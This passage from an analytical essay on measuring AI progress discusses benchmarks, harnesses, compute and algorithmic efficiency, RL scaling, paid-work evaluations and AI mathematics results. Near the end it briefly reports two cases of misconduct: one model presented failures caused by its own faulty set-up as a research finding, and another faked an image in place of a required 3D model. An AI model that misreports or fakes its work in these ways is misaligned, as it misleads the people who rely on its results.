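Random guessing scores 25%, so GPT-2 had learned little that the test could detect. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that answered every valid question correctly would score near 93%. A score of, say, 97% would not be a better result, because the model would have to reproduce mistakes in the answer key. GPT-4 was already within 7 points of 93%. The ECI rose more than three times as much from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 as from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, while the gain on MMLU was smaller in the second step than in the first. MMLU alone would therefore give the misleading impression that progress almost stopped in 2023.

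Researchers have to change tests between generations because models saturate the old ones. Epoch AI compared the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 with the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 using different benchmarks for each, choosing widely cited ones on which the earlier model had scored poorly. Both steps looked large. But choosing benchmarks this way makes a large gain likely for any generation, because the tests with the lowest starting scores have the most room for improvement. Epoch AI calls its approach naive and plans a more objective one.

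METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, grew 36-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 25-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The first step took about 33 months and the second 29, so the horizon doubled every 6.5 months and then every 6.2, which is nearly the same pace. Yet METR found much faster growth from 2024 on. Most of that speed-up doesn't show in this comparison because the second step starts in March 2023 and includes a slower year.

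### Leaked questions, better tools and missing models

Test questions can end up in training data, so that a model recalls an answer instead of working it out. This tends to raise the newer model's score more, because published questions have had longer to spread. One remedy is to write new questions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* includes such a check for ExploitBench, in which models turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the original test, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.5%. On vulnerabilities from the preceding three months, they scored 39.0% and 5.5%.

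Both models did far worse on the new set, which could mean that old answers had leaked or that the new tasks were harder. But leaked answers are unlikely to explain Astra's lead, because the lead grew from 21.5 to 33.5 points on the new set.

The software around a model, called a harness, can matter as much as the model. The harness controls which tools the model can use and what the model remembers between steps, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games whose rules and goals a model has to discover by playing. Buntz (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* that every frontier model scored below 1% when the test came out. OpenAI's launch table gives Astra 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8%, with a note that Astra used OpenAI's own harness.

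ARC Prize, which runs the test, reports results for both harnesses in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. From one request to the next, the standard harness keeps only the notes the model writes, while the other also keeps its hidden reasoning.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
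| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra's score more than triples between low and maximum effort with the standard harness, but barely changes with the other. Which harness is fairer depends on the question. A customer choosing a product wants to know how each model does with the best software available for it, while testers measuring how much the model itself has improved have to give both models the same harness. OpenAI's note mentions only Astra, so Sol's 7.8% presumably comes from the standard harness. In that case, the gain with the same harness is 55 points instead of 92, which is still very large.

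Safeguards can make a model hard to test. When outside testers tried Claude Fable 5, its safeguards refused some requests and passed others to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. The testing firm Artificial Analysis recorded this on about 8% of its tasks, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. If the stronger model would solve 70% of those tasks and the weaker one 50%, passing them all on would lower the overall score by 1.6 percentage points, while counting them all as failures would lower it by 5.6. Either way, the score measures the product customers get and understates what the model can do.

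Testers had no access to Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic did not release publicly. Unreleased models also distort the apparent timing of progress. If a company holds one finished model back for seven months and the next for two, the release dates are five months closer together than the completion dates. Progress would then seem to speed up because the company had become quicker to publish.

### A fair comparison, applied to GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra

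These problems suggest a procedure:

1. Choose the two models before looking at their scores, and match them by price and purpose.
2. Take both scores from the same tester, the same version of the test and the same date.
3. Give both models the same harness, and record how much time or money each one used.
4. Set aside tests on which either model is close to the maximum, and include some with questions too new to have leaked.
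5. Report every remaining test, because an average can hide large differences between skills.
6. Calculate a yearly rate only if the models are far enough apart in time for the gain to be much larger than the uncertainty.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 and GPT-6 Astra about eight weeks later. They are a reasonable match because Sol was the highest-scoring of the three GPT-5.6 models on the ECI, and Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Astra cost only about 15% more per programming task than Sol when both ran at maximum effort.

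Most of the available scores come from OpenAI, which chose the tests and reported each model's best result at any effort level. The fourth step removes several of these tests, including GPQA, where Sol already scored 94.6%, and a set of very hard mathematics problems on which Astra reached 97.6%. Here is a selection of the remaining scores, using the standard harness for ARC-AGI-3.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Gain in points |
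|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 (unfamiliar games) | 7.8% | 62.7% | 54.9 |
| Terminal-Bench Science (scientific computing) | 22.4% | 64.6% | 42.2 |
| ExploitBench, recent vulnerabilities | 5.5% | 39.0% | 33.5 |
| AutomationBench (professional workflows) | 18.1% | 41.4% | 23.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line work) | 37.3% | 57.9% | 20.6 |
| OSWorld 2.0 (using a computer) | 65.7% | 72.6% | 6.9 |
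| GeneBench Pro (genetics) | 32.3% | 37.1% | 4.8 |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 72.7% | 74.1% | 1.4 |
| LifeSciBench (life sciences) | 59.9% | 60.3% | 0.4 |

Astra is much better than Sol at several kinds of long, interactive work and hardly better at others. Some of the improvement doesn't show up in scores. For example, Astra took about 40 minutes per task on OSWorld, while Sol took about 75.

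Combined scores differ on how much Astra improved on Sol. In OpenAI's table, the two models are almost level on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, at 61.2 and 60.9. On the same firm's index of programming agents, the table shows a gain of 1.9 points, but Artificial Analysis reported a gain of 7 at maximum effort. Different settings or versions of the index may explain the difference, which is why the second step matters. Artificial Analysis also found that Astra gave false answers instead of admitting ignorance much less often than Sol (51% versus 92%). On long office projects, Astra rated about 90 Elo points higher, so it should win roughly 63% of direct comparisons.

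On the ECI, Sol scored 161.1 in the September data, and Epoch AI later gave Astra 169. The 8-point gap is approximate because the scores come from different versions of the index. Over eight weeks, it works out to more than 50 points a year, an absurd rate that results from dividing by such a short interval. Measured from GPT-5.5 Pro, which came out in April and was OpenAI's previous best model on the index, the rate is about 20 points a year. Even that doesn't establish a faster pace, because Astra's score was within the range expected from Epoch AI's existing trend.

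## How much comes from compute, from data and from better methods

Effective compute, which counts better methods and data as well as raw operations, grows as the product of two factors:

growth in effective compute = growth in physical compute × growth in efficiency.

Suppose physical compute triples in a year, and better methods and data cut the compute needed for a given ability to a sixth. Effective compute then grows 18-fold. Logarithms turn this product into a sum, ln 3 + ln 6 = 1.10 + 1.79 = 2.89, so better methods and data account for 1.79/2.89, or about 62%, of the growth. Logarithms are appropriate here because scores on capability indices rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute.

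The efficiency figure is very uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold. The table holds growth in physical compute at threefold.

| Efficiency gain per year | Growth in effective compute | Share from efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 6-fold | 39% |
| 3-fold | 9-fold | 50% |
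| 6-fold | 18-fold | 62% |
| 10-fold | 30-fold | 68% |
| 50-fold | 150-fold | 78% |

Each factor's share of progress is much less uncertain than the rate. But a large share for either factor doesn't show that progress is accelerating, since both may contribute the same amount every year.

### Physical compute

"Compute growth" can refer to several quantities. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) uses an estimate that the training compute of notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year. Space War's *Training compute for notable AI models is doubling roughly every five months* (2026) cites a faster rate, equal to 5.3-fold a year, from Stanford's 2025 AI Index. Two Epoch AI pieces measure chips: Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* counts the total supply, and Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling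 every 9 months* counts each quarter's sales. Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* measures spending.

| Quantity | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Training compute of notable models | 4.1-fold |
| Computing power of all AI chips, since 2022 | 3.3-fold |
| Computing power of the chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5-fold |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4-fold |
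| OpenAI's spending on compute | 3-fold |

If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in total computing capacity must eventually settle at the same rate. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, puts the latest yearly growth at 2.6-fold, which is already close.

Growth in chip sales peaked in 2023 and then slowed, while capability started rising faster in 2024. The new chips of 2023 may have contributed to that acceleration after a delay. But they don't explain well why the faster pace lasted, because hardware growth has been slower ever since.

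### What Anthropic disclosed

In December 2026, Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. He said Anthropic had used under 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, and that outsiders had typically overestimated the compute used. According to 机器之心, Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, added that many of the models used far fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Both men had worked on the 2020 scaling laws.

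GPT-4 used about 2 × 10²⁵ training operations in 2023. If compute had grown fourfold each year, the largest training runs would have reached about 1.3 × 10²⁷ three years later. A model that advanced the frontier in 2026 with under 10²⁶ operations had less than five times GPT-4's compute, so most of its advantage over GPT-4 must have come from something other than compute.

However, "most" allows for exceptions. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, notes that Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning, but a commenter points out that the strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10²⁶. Anthropic had corrected an outside guess before. In a note published by Willison (2025), a writer says Anthropic told them that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and that future models would be much bigger.

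A training run of 10²⁶ operations costs a small fraction of what Anthropic spends on compute. If a chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, the run takes 69 million chip-hours and costs about $140 million. That is 1.4% of the nearly $10 billion that Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. The rest went to serving customers, other training runs and experiments. Kaplan nonetheless calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

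### How researchers estimate efficiency

In 2024, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues analysed hundreds of language models and estimated that efficiency had improved about 22,000-fold from 2012 to 2023, or 2.8-fold a year. Physical compute grew about ten-millionfold in the same period, so efficiency supplied about 38% of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale. They assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. But developers with more compute may also have better methods, which makes the effects of compute and methods hard to separate. Parker Whitfill argued that correcting for this could reduce the estimate by about a factor of ten.

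*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) tries to avoid the problem by comparing models that one developer trained in the same way at different sizes. It relates a model's ability C to its training compute F by

C = k ln F + b,

where k is the ability gained from more compute and b is the quality of the methods and data. The researchers estimated k separately from three families of Meta's Llama models, each with four models, and got an average of 0.168. Given that value, they calculated b for other models and found that it rose by 0.297 a year at the frontier. The compute needed for a fixed ability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

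| Family used to estimate k | k | Yearly rise in b | Efficiency gain per year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5-fold | 2 to 10 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4-fold | 1 to 10 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20-fold | 7 to 50 |

A low k raises the estimate in two ways. Extra compute explains less of the improvement, so b must account for more, and developers would need a larger increase in compute to match any given rise in b. The researchers trust the Llama 3.1 estimate least but had no strong reason to leave it out.

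The same equation gives a rough estimate of how much of the 1.05-unit gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 came from training compute. GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which had about ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute, so a tenfold increase is a reasonable upper limit. At the average k, that would add 0.168 × ln 10, or 0.39 units, which is 37% of the gap. The three separate values of k give 26% to 44%. Some of the remainder comes from the far greater inference compute GPT-5 uses to answer, rather than from better methods in the usual sense.

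Other estimates differ widely. Epoch AI's list includes threefold a year from Whitfill, Snodin and Becker and a median of sixteenfold from Scher. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* considers a still higher rate, based on how quickly later models match earlier ones with less compute. Such comparisons can be badly misleading over short periods. About a month after xAI released Grok 4, GPT-5 matched it with roughly a fifth of the compute, which would imply an absurd annual rate of 5¹², or 240-millionfold.

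A threefold estimate in 2024 and a sixfold one in 2025 don't show that efficiency gains sped up, because the methods differ and each estimate falls within the other's interval.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

All these calculations assume that an improvement saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by removing inventions from a small modern transformer and measuring how much more compute it needed. Most of the inventions reduced compute by less than a factor of two. Together, the inventions and the switch from the LSTM, an older type of network, reduced it 7.9-fold, although multiplying the separate savings would give 21.7-fold.

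The gain from switching from LSTMs to transformers grew with scale, because the transformer's loss fell more steeply. When researchers trained both types at a range of sizes, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach one loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one.

A short calculation shows why this matters. Suppose the reducible loss is aC⁻ᵅ with the old method and bC⁻ᵝ with the new one, where β is larger than α. To match the new method at compute C, the old one needs f times as much, where

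f = (a/b)^(1/α) · C^((β − α)/α).

If β is 30% larger than α, f grows as C to the power 0.3, and each tenfold increase in compute doubles the new method's advantage. Measured efficiency then rises every year that compute rises, even if nobody invents another method.

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their results to 2023 levels of compute, added estimates for inventions they had not tested, and accounted for a 3,360-fold gain since 2012.

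| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| LSTMs to the transformers of 2020 | 352 |
| Dividing compute between model size and text as Chinchilla did | 3.7 |
| Everything else | 2.6 |

The first two sources depend on scale and make up 88% of the total, measured in logarithms. The measured rate of improvement also depends heavily on the baseline. A series of ever larger transformers of one design improves by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but shows no improvement relative to ordinary transformers, because its advantage over them stays constant at twofold.

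The extrapolation is very long, since the largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters. Nobody has spent years learning how to scale up LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap between them and transformers. The experiments also leave out reinforcement learning and the effects of data. They are good evidence that some savings grow with scale, but weak evidence for the exact figure of 88%.

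### Better data or better models?

The term "algorithmic progress" usually covers better data as well as better methods. Patel and Han separated the two by training models on combinations of public training recipes and datasets, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. The oldest recipe was GPT-2's and the newest was from OLMo 2, an open model. The 2019 dataset had about 9 billion tokens from pages linked on Reddit. The 2025 dataset drew on scrapes of the whole web, filtered by a program trained to recognise useful text.

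At 10¹⁹ operations, six years of improvements in data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and six years of improvements in model recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, data accounted for about two thirds of the combined gain. The two effects were nearly independent, as adding a separate effect for each recipe and each dataset explained 88% of the variation in scores.

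Together, the gains multiply to about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. That is far below sixfold, partly because the experiment covers only public methods and pretraining. The small gain from recipes is consistent with Gundlach and colleagues' finding that most changes to the transformer since 2017 save little compute at small scale.

The result may not hold for frontier models, which use millions of times as much compute. A small model has little capacity, so it benefits greatly from training on only useful text, whereas a large model can also absorb poor text. Strict filtering can even harm a large model, because it leaves so little text that the developer has to repeat it many times, which works worse than using more text of lower average quality.

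Patel and Han also think the experiment undervalues model research. Much of that research makes large runs possible by preventing training from becoming unstable or exhausting the chips' memory. In runs of 10¹⁹ operations, these problems hardly arise, so solving them saves almost nothing.

The tests may also overstate the benefit of better data. They are mostly easy multiple-choice questions, and a filter that selects text resembling exam material could improve those scores more than other abilities. Gundlach and colleagues cite a larger comparison, at 10²⁰ to 10²² operations, in which the efficiency of most older web datasets was within a factor of three of one another, although the best new one was about ten times as efficient. Better data is clearly a major source of progress, but its share at the frontier is unknown.

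### Is there enough text?

If pretraining progress comes largely from data, it could stall when developers run out of good text. According to Space War, training datasets have been doubling about every eight months. That is tenfold growth in a little over two years, much faster than people write new web pages.

Developers also use more text per parameter than is optimal under the Chinchilla scaling law, because smaller models are cheaper to run. Patel and Han estimate that they use up to 100 times as much. A training run of 10²⁶ operations needs about 18 trillion tokens at the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. At 2,000 tokens per parameter, the same compute trains a model a tenth of the size on about 180 trillion tokens.

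Developers can respond to a shortage of good text by repeating text, accepting worse text or having models write new text. Patel and Han did not test this last option, synthetic data, and say they have no particular reason to expect a stall, but they regard the question as crucial. The loss of OpenAI's models fell steeply in 2026, which is some evidence that a shortage hasn't stopped pretraining progress. The evidence is limited because OpenAI measures that loss on code, which may be easier to produce in quantity than other good text.

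The existing supply of text would also last longer if training runs grew slowly. If Anthropic can advance the frontier with training runs of under 10²⁶ operations, its need for text grows more slowly than the old compute trend implies.

### Reinforcement learning and inference compute

In pretraining, the model can learn something from every token. In reinforcement learning (RL), an attempt of 10,000 tokens may end in a single pass or fail, which carries at most one bit of information. If the model passes only 1% of the time, an attempt yields 0.08 bits on average. Tasks that take ten times as many tokens require ten times as much compute for each result. RL can still be worthwhile because the little information it provides is about exactly the skill the developer wants.

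Expanding RL also took little compute at first. The table starts with 1 unit of compute for RL and 100 for pretraining, the typical ratio before reasoning models, and keeps pretraining constant.

| RL compute | Total | Increase in the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | |
| 10 | 110 | 9% |
| 100 | 200 | 82% |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 450% |

The first tenfold increase in reinforcement learning (RL) compute adds almost nothing to the total cost of training, while the third multiplies it by 5.5. Ord wrote in October 2025 that developers had already scaled up RL about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost. Another millionfold increase would raise the total about a millionfold, which no developer could afford.

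Unlike training compute, inference compute costs developers money every time someone uses the model. If longer reasoning raises the cost of an answer from one cent to ten, a billion answers cost $90 million more. Ord therefore expects the gains from scaling to weaken and the cost per use to stay high. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* accepts that these costs matter in the short run but argues that the price of any given level of ability falls quickly. Ord's cost data covered only models that were the best available at release, so they don't show how cheap the same ability later became.

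Li calculates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, much faster than raw computing power. But Sevilla, in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, finds that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Developers may therefore be unable to keep lengthening every answer, even as each token gets cheaper.

### Was the speed-up temporary?

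Reasoning models brought a large gain at first. Ho and Berg estimated in 2025, in work cited by Epoch AI, that this gain was roughly equal to using ten times as much pretraining compute on tests such as GPQA and MATH. With the average k from the Llama models, a tenfold gain is worth about 9 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), but the measured jump was nearly 5 points. The difference is plausible because science and mathematics tests benefit more than most from written reasoning.

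If cheap early growth in RL caused the faster pace after 2024, each company should speed up once, when it starts to expand RL, and later slow down. The separate breaks at OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025 fit the predicted speedup, and nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's break can't be the same expansion of RL happening later. Many people attribute Anthropic's break to coding agents, but nobody gave that explanation for OpenAI's, because the agents of 2024 were too weak.

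The predicted slowdown had not appeared by November 2026. RL may still have had room to grow, or other improvements may have taken over. The faster fall in OpenAI's loss, which Cotra and Denain analysed, shows that RL was no longer the company's only source of rapid progress in 2026. The argument from low starting points therefore holds for RL but is too narrow to predict the pace of AI progress as a whole.

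Some people expect another jump above the trend because they think companies scaled up RL with poor practice tasks and will gain much more once they have good ones. Redwood Research's *Trust me bro just one more RL scale* considers such a jump unlikely. Better tasks have been part of the existing trend, so further improvement may be needed just to stay on it.

### Efficiency research needs compute

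*My picture of the present in AI* (2026) attributes perhaps 60% or 80% of AI progress to better algorithms, in line with the 62% in the opening example. That share does not imply that progress would continue at 62% of its pace if compute stopped growing.

One reason is that some efficiency gains grow with scale. Suppose compute triples each year and efficiency rises sixfold, but part of the efficiency gain is proportional to compute to the power 0.3. That part contributes 3^0.3, or 1.39-fold, and new inventions contribute the remaining 4.3-fold. If compute stopped growing, effective compute would grow 4.3-fold a year instead of sixfold. Crediting the scale-dependent part to compute raises compute's share of the original growth from 38% to 49%.

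Researchers also need compute to find improvements. Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, said that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Others may look useless until someone tries them in a large run. Epoch AI remarks that training GPT-2 to reason in writing would probably have been a waste of time, but the same idea became very important for models of GPT-4's size and above. A company with less compute for experiments would discover fewer such ideas and take longer to reject the bad ones.

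Accounting choices also make it harder to separate gains from compute and gains from better methods. DistilBERT, a small model trained to imitate a larger one called BERT, kept 97% of BERT's abilities with 3% of the training compute. This is a thirtyfold gain in efficiency only if we leave out the compute that trained BERT. The same problem arises when a large model writes training data for a smaller one. Methods can also get too little credit. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* explains that engineers have to keep inventing ways to use ever larger groups of chips efficiently. If they keep the chips as busy as before, an outsider sees only larger training runs and credits the whole gain to compute.

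The way a company measures progress determines how much scale-dependent savings distort its own figures. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses that companies compare their methods every few months. Methods developed that close together share nearly all their older inventions, so the growing advantage of transformers over LSTMs cancels out, and the comparison mostly captures what is new. That advantage does not cancel out in estimates that span a decade. Davidson asks companies to publish their internal measurements, which would show how large the recent gains are at the scale the companies use.

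## Paid work, research results and forecasts as signs of qualitative change

A model can cross a threshold that matters outside any test, such as doing work a client would pay for or proving something no mathematician could. This is a qualitative change in the model's usefulness. The underlying ability may have jumped, or it may have improved smoothly until it passed the threshold. Distinguishing the two requires results from below the threshold as well as above it.

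### Freelance projects that a client would accept

The most direct measure of how well AI does paid work is the *Remote Labor Index* (RLI; Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). It contains 240 finished projects, mostly bought from freelancers, in 23 fields including architecture, video and data analysis. Each project includes the client's brief, the input files and the work the professional delivered. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200.

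An AI agent gets the brief and the files and produces its own version. Three evaluators compare it with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that are accepted, with no partial credit.

Manus, the best agent in October 2025, passed 2.5% of the projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the results up to July 2026, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives the November results. The number of projects can be calculated from the percentages.

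| Model or agent | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

Random variation in the choice of projects gives the last two scores standard errors of about 3 points, so chance can't explain a 20-point gap.

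Some of the rise up to July came from a better set-up. The Center for AI Safety gave the newer models up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticised the work until it accepted the result or the budget ran out. The budget per project was $150 for Fable 5 and $50 for the others. The scores are therefore a better measure of what a customer could get at each date than of the models alone.

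The evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time in 2025, but two people who each accepted a random 3% of projects would also agree on about 94%. Agreement is a more serious test now that nearly half the verdicts could be either acceptance or rejection, and Mazeika and colleagues expected it to fall as AI work became more complex. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, a review of the benchmark, gives the verdict "Not enough info".

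Manus passed 2.5% of the projects but earned only 1.2% of their total value, because the ones it passed were cheaper than average. The RLI also leaves out work that involves talking to the client or working in a team, so even a score of 100% would not show that an AI can do all remote work.

### How a 5-point step can double the acceptance rate

GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 shared the top of the ECI in October 2026. Fable 5.2 then raised the record from 169 to 174, an unusually large step but far from a doubling. This fits the RLI result because, under the ECI's formula, a given gain in ability always adds the same amount to the log-odds of success on a test, ln(p/(1 − p)). The resulting change in the percentage depends on the starting score.

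The scores of two OpenAI models give a rough value of the slope α for the RLI. GPT-5 scored 1.7% with an ECI of 150, and Astra scored 20.8% with an ECI of 169. The log-odds rose by 2.74 over 19 ECI points, so α is about 0.14.

| RLI score before | Score after a gain of 5 ECI points |
|---|---|
| 1.7% | 3.4% |
| 20.8% | 35% |
| 41.3% | 59% |
| 90% | 95% |

On this estimate, a model 5 points above Astra should score about 35%, and Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%. The estimate is crude, since GPT-5 passed only four projects and worked with a weaker set-up. But an α of about 0.2 would be enough to account for the whole rise, and Epoch AI's value for ARC-AGI is 0.21. Most of the doubling is what we would expect when models reach the steep part of an ordinary test's curve.

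The pace over the year supports the same conclusion. From the launch of the RLI to the release of Fable 5 in June 2026, the log-odds of the record score rose by 2.0 in a little over seven months. From Fable 5 to Fable 5.2, they rose by 1.3 in five months. Both rises work out to about 0.27 a month, although the first added 13 percentage points and the second 25. Since the improved set-up contributed to the first rise, progress in the models themselves may have sped up somewhat.

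The agents also made visible progress, even though none passed more than 2.5% of the projects. In 2025, evaluators compared the agents' work with each other's as well as with the professional's, and newer models generally beat older ones.

Still, the RLI gain is large by comparison with other tests in Anthropic's table, even in log-odds.

| Test | Opus 5.5 | Fable 5.2 | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
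|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboDojo (simulated robot) | 39.4% | 64.9% | 25.5 | 1.05 |
| Remote Labor Index | 21.3% | 41.3% | 20.0 | 0.96 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science (research) | 58.7% | 74.6% | 15.9 | 0.73 |
| AutomationBench (business workflows) | 42.5% | 51.4% | 8.9 | 0.36 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 67.7% | 74.2% | 6.5 | 0.32 |
| OSWorld 2.1 (using a computer) | 87.2% | 89.3% | 2.1 | 0.20 |
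| FrontierCode 2.0 (programming) | 45.5% | 49.1% | 3.6 | 0.14 |

Unequal gains are normal because the same improvement in ability raises scores more on some tests than on others. But Fable 5.2 may also have improved more at the skills needed for freelance projects and robot control, such as working with images and three-dimensional objects. A single combined score hides such differences by averaging them.

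In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that the RLI result alone establishes that the model can handle "previously impossible tasks". Fable 5.2 must have passed at least 48 projects that Opus 5.5 failed. But a model with a 30% chance of completing a project will usually fail a single attempt, so one failure doesn't show that the project was impossible. Repeated attempts by Opus 5.5 would distinguish the projects it can't complete from those it completes only some of the time.

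### From olympiad problems to open conjectures

Mathematics is the strongest case of qualitative change. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students whose problems all have known solutions. In July 2026, AFP reported in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* that systems from Huawei and Xiaohongshu had earned full marks. By September, Latent Space was describing GPT-6 Astra as "completely saturating" the hardest versions of FrontierMath.

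That autumn's results concerned previously unsolved problems. On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that solved or made progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (October 2026). Later that month, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as OpenAI described in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026).

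In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports that Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP on 23 November. This algebraic relative of the P ≠ NP problem had been open since the late 1970s. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also obtained with AI, came the same month. In physics, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports solutions to two open problems about black holes.

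These are qualitative changes in how useful models are to mathematicians. A model that solves only problems people have already solved adds no theorems, however high it scores. Once it can solve problems harder than the hardest ones people can do, each further solution is a discovery, so the value of its work changes abruptly even if its ability rises smoothly.

It is harder to establish whether the ability itself jumped. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts Astra at 170 on Epoch AI's scale for mathematics, compared with 166 on the general index at that time. Four points is three or four months of progress at the usual pace, so mathematics was somewhat ahead of other skills. But a test on which the model gets 97.6% has almost no room to register a jump, and the model behind the October manuscripts was stronger than anything OpenAI had released.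 The evidence is consistent with either a smooth trend or a sudden improvement beyond the range of existing tests.

### Attempts, successes and "firsts"

Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. Based on that total, the model solved or advanced about 9% of them. How impressive that is depends on how hard the problems were and how much effort people had already put into them. OpenAI could test whether the ability had jumped by giving the same problems to its earlier models. If GPT-5.6 Sol solved 5%, the trend would look smooth. If it solved none, a jump would be more plausible, though a smooth but steep rise from near zero could produce the same result.

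A list of "firsts" is weak evidence of a model's ability without the number of attempts. Suppose a model solves 1% of the open problems it tries. It has about a one-in-three chance of solving at least one in 40 attempts, but should solve about 40 in 4,000. A company could therefore produce a long list of discoveries with the same model by paying for a hundred times as many attempts. News reports rarely cover failed attempts, and people choose which successes count as milestones after they happen.

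Steady progress can also produce clusters of firsts. If many open problems are about equally hard, a model that improves at a constant rate will solve few of them at first, then many within a short time, then few again. The rush of theorems in autumn 2026 may be such a cluster. If it is, new theorems should become less frequent once models have solved the problems within reach, unless they begin to find good new problems.

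Even a low success rate is useful in mathematics, because a computer can check many of the results. About 45% of OpenAI's papers came with code for a proof checker, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026). At a 9% success rate, one result takes about eleven attempts, and the failures use only computing time if a program can reject them. An expert who needed a day to check each attempt would take sixteen working years to check 4,000. Even after choosing which papers to post, OpenAI had to withdraw three the next day because of a sign error.

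### Where the line is harder to cross

In most office work, no program can check whether a result is good enough. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested six models on 11 tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that would apply to an employee's work. But no model passed any task, because work that misses even one requirement needs correction.

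The models did best on clearly defined parts, such as coding, and worst on open-ended ones. They could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. A competent researcher would have noticed the faulty set-up, but the report could easily mislead a reader who did not check.

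One task is now an exception. Fable 5.1 usually makes an acceptable basic chart on the first try, so Hong and colleagues removed that task from the evaluation, and Epoch AI now partly automates it. Gradual improvement can change how people work in this way, once a model becomes good enough at a task. But because the tasks that models can do are removed, the results will tend to show models failing everything. The number of tasks removed each year would be a better sign of progress than the results on those that remain.

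AI judges can't yet check this work reliably. The Center for AI Safety tuned one to match human verdicts on older models and then applied it to newer ones. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom it was supposed to model in 3D, and only someone who opened the 3D file could tell. Work that looks better without being better will raise an automated score, so gains on tests with AI judges are weaker evidence than gains on the human-judged RLI.

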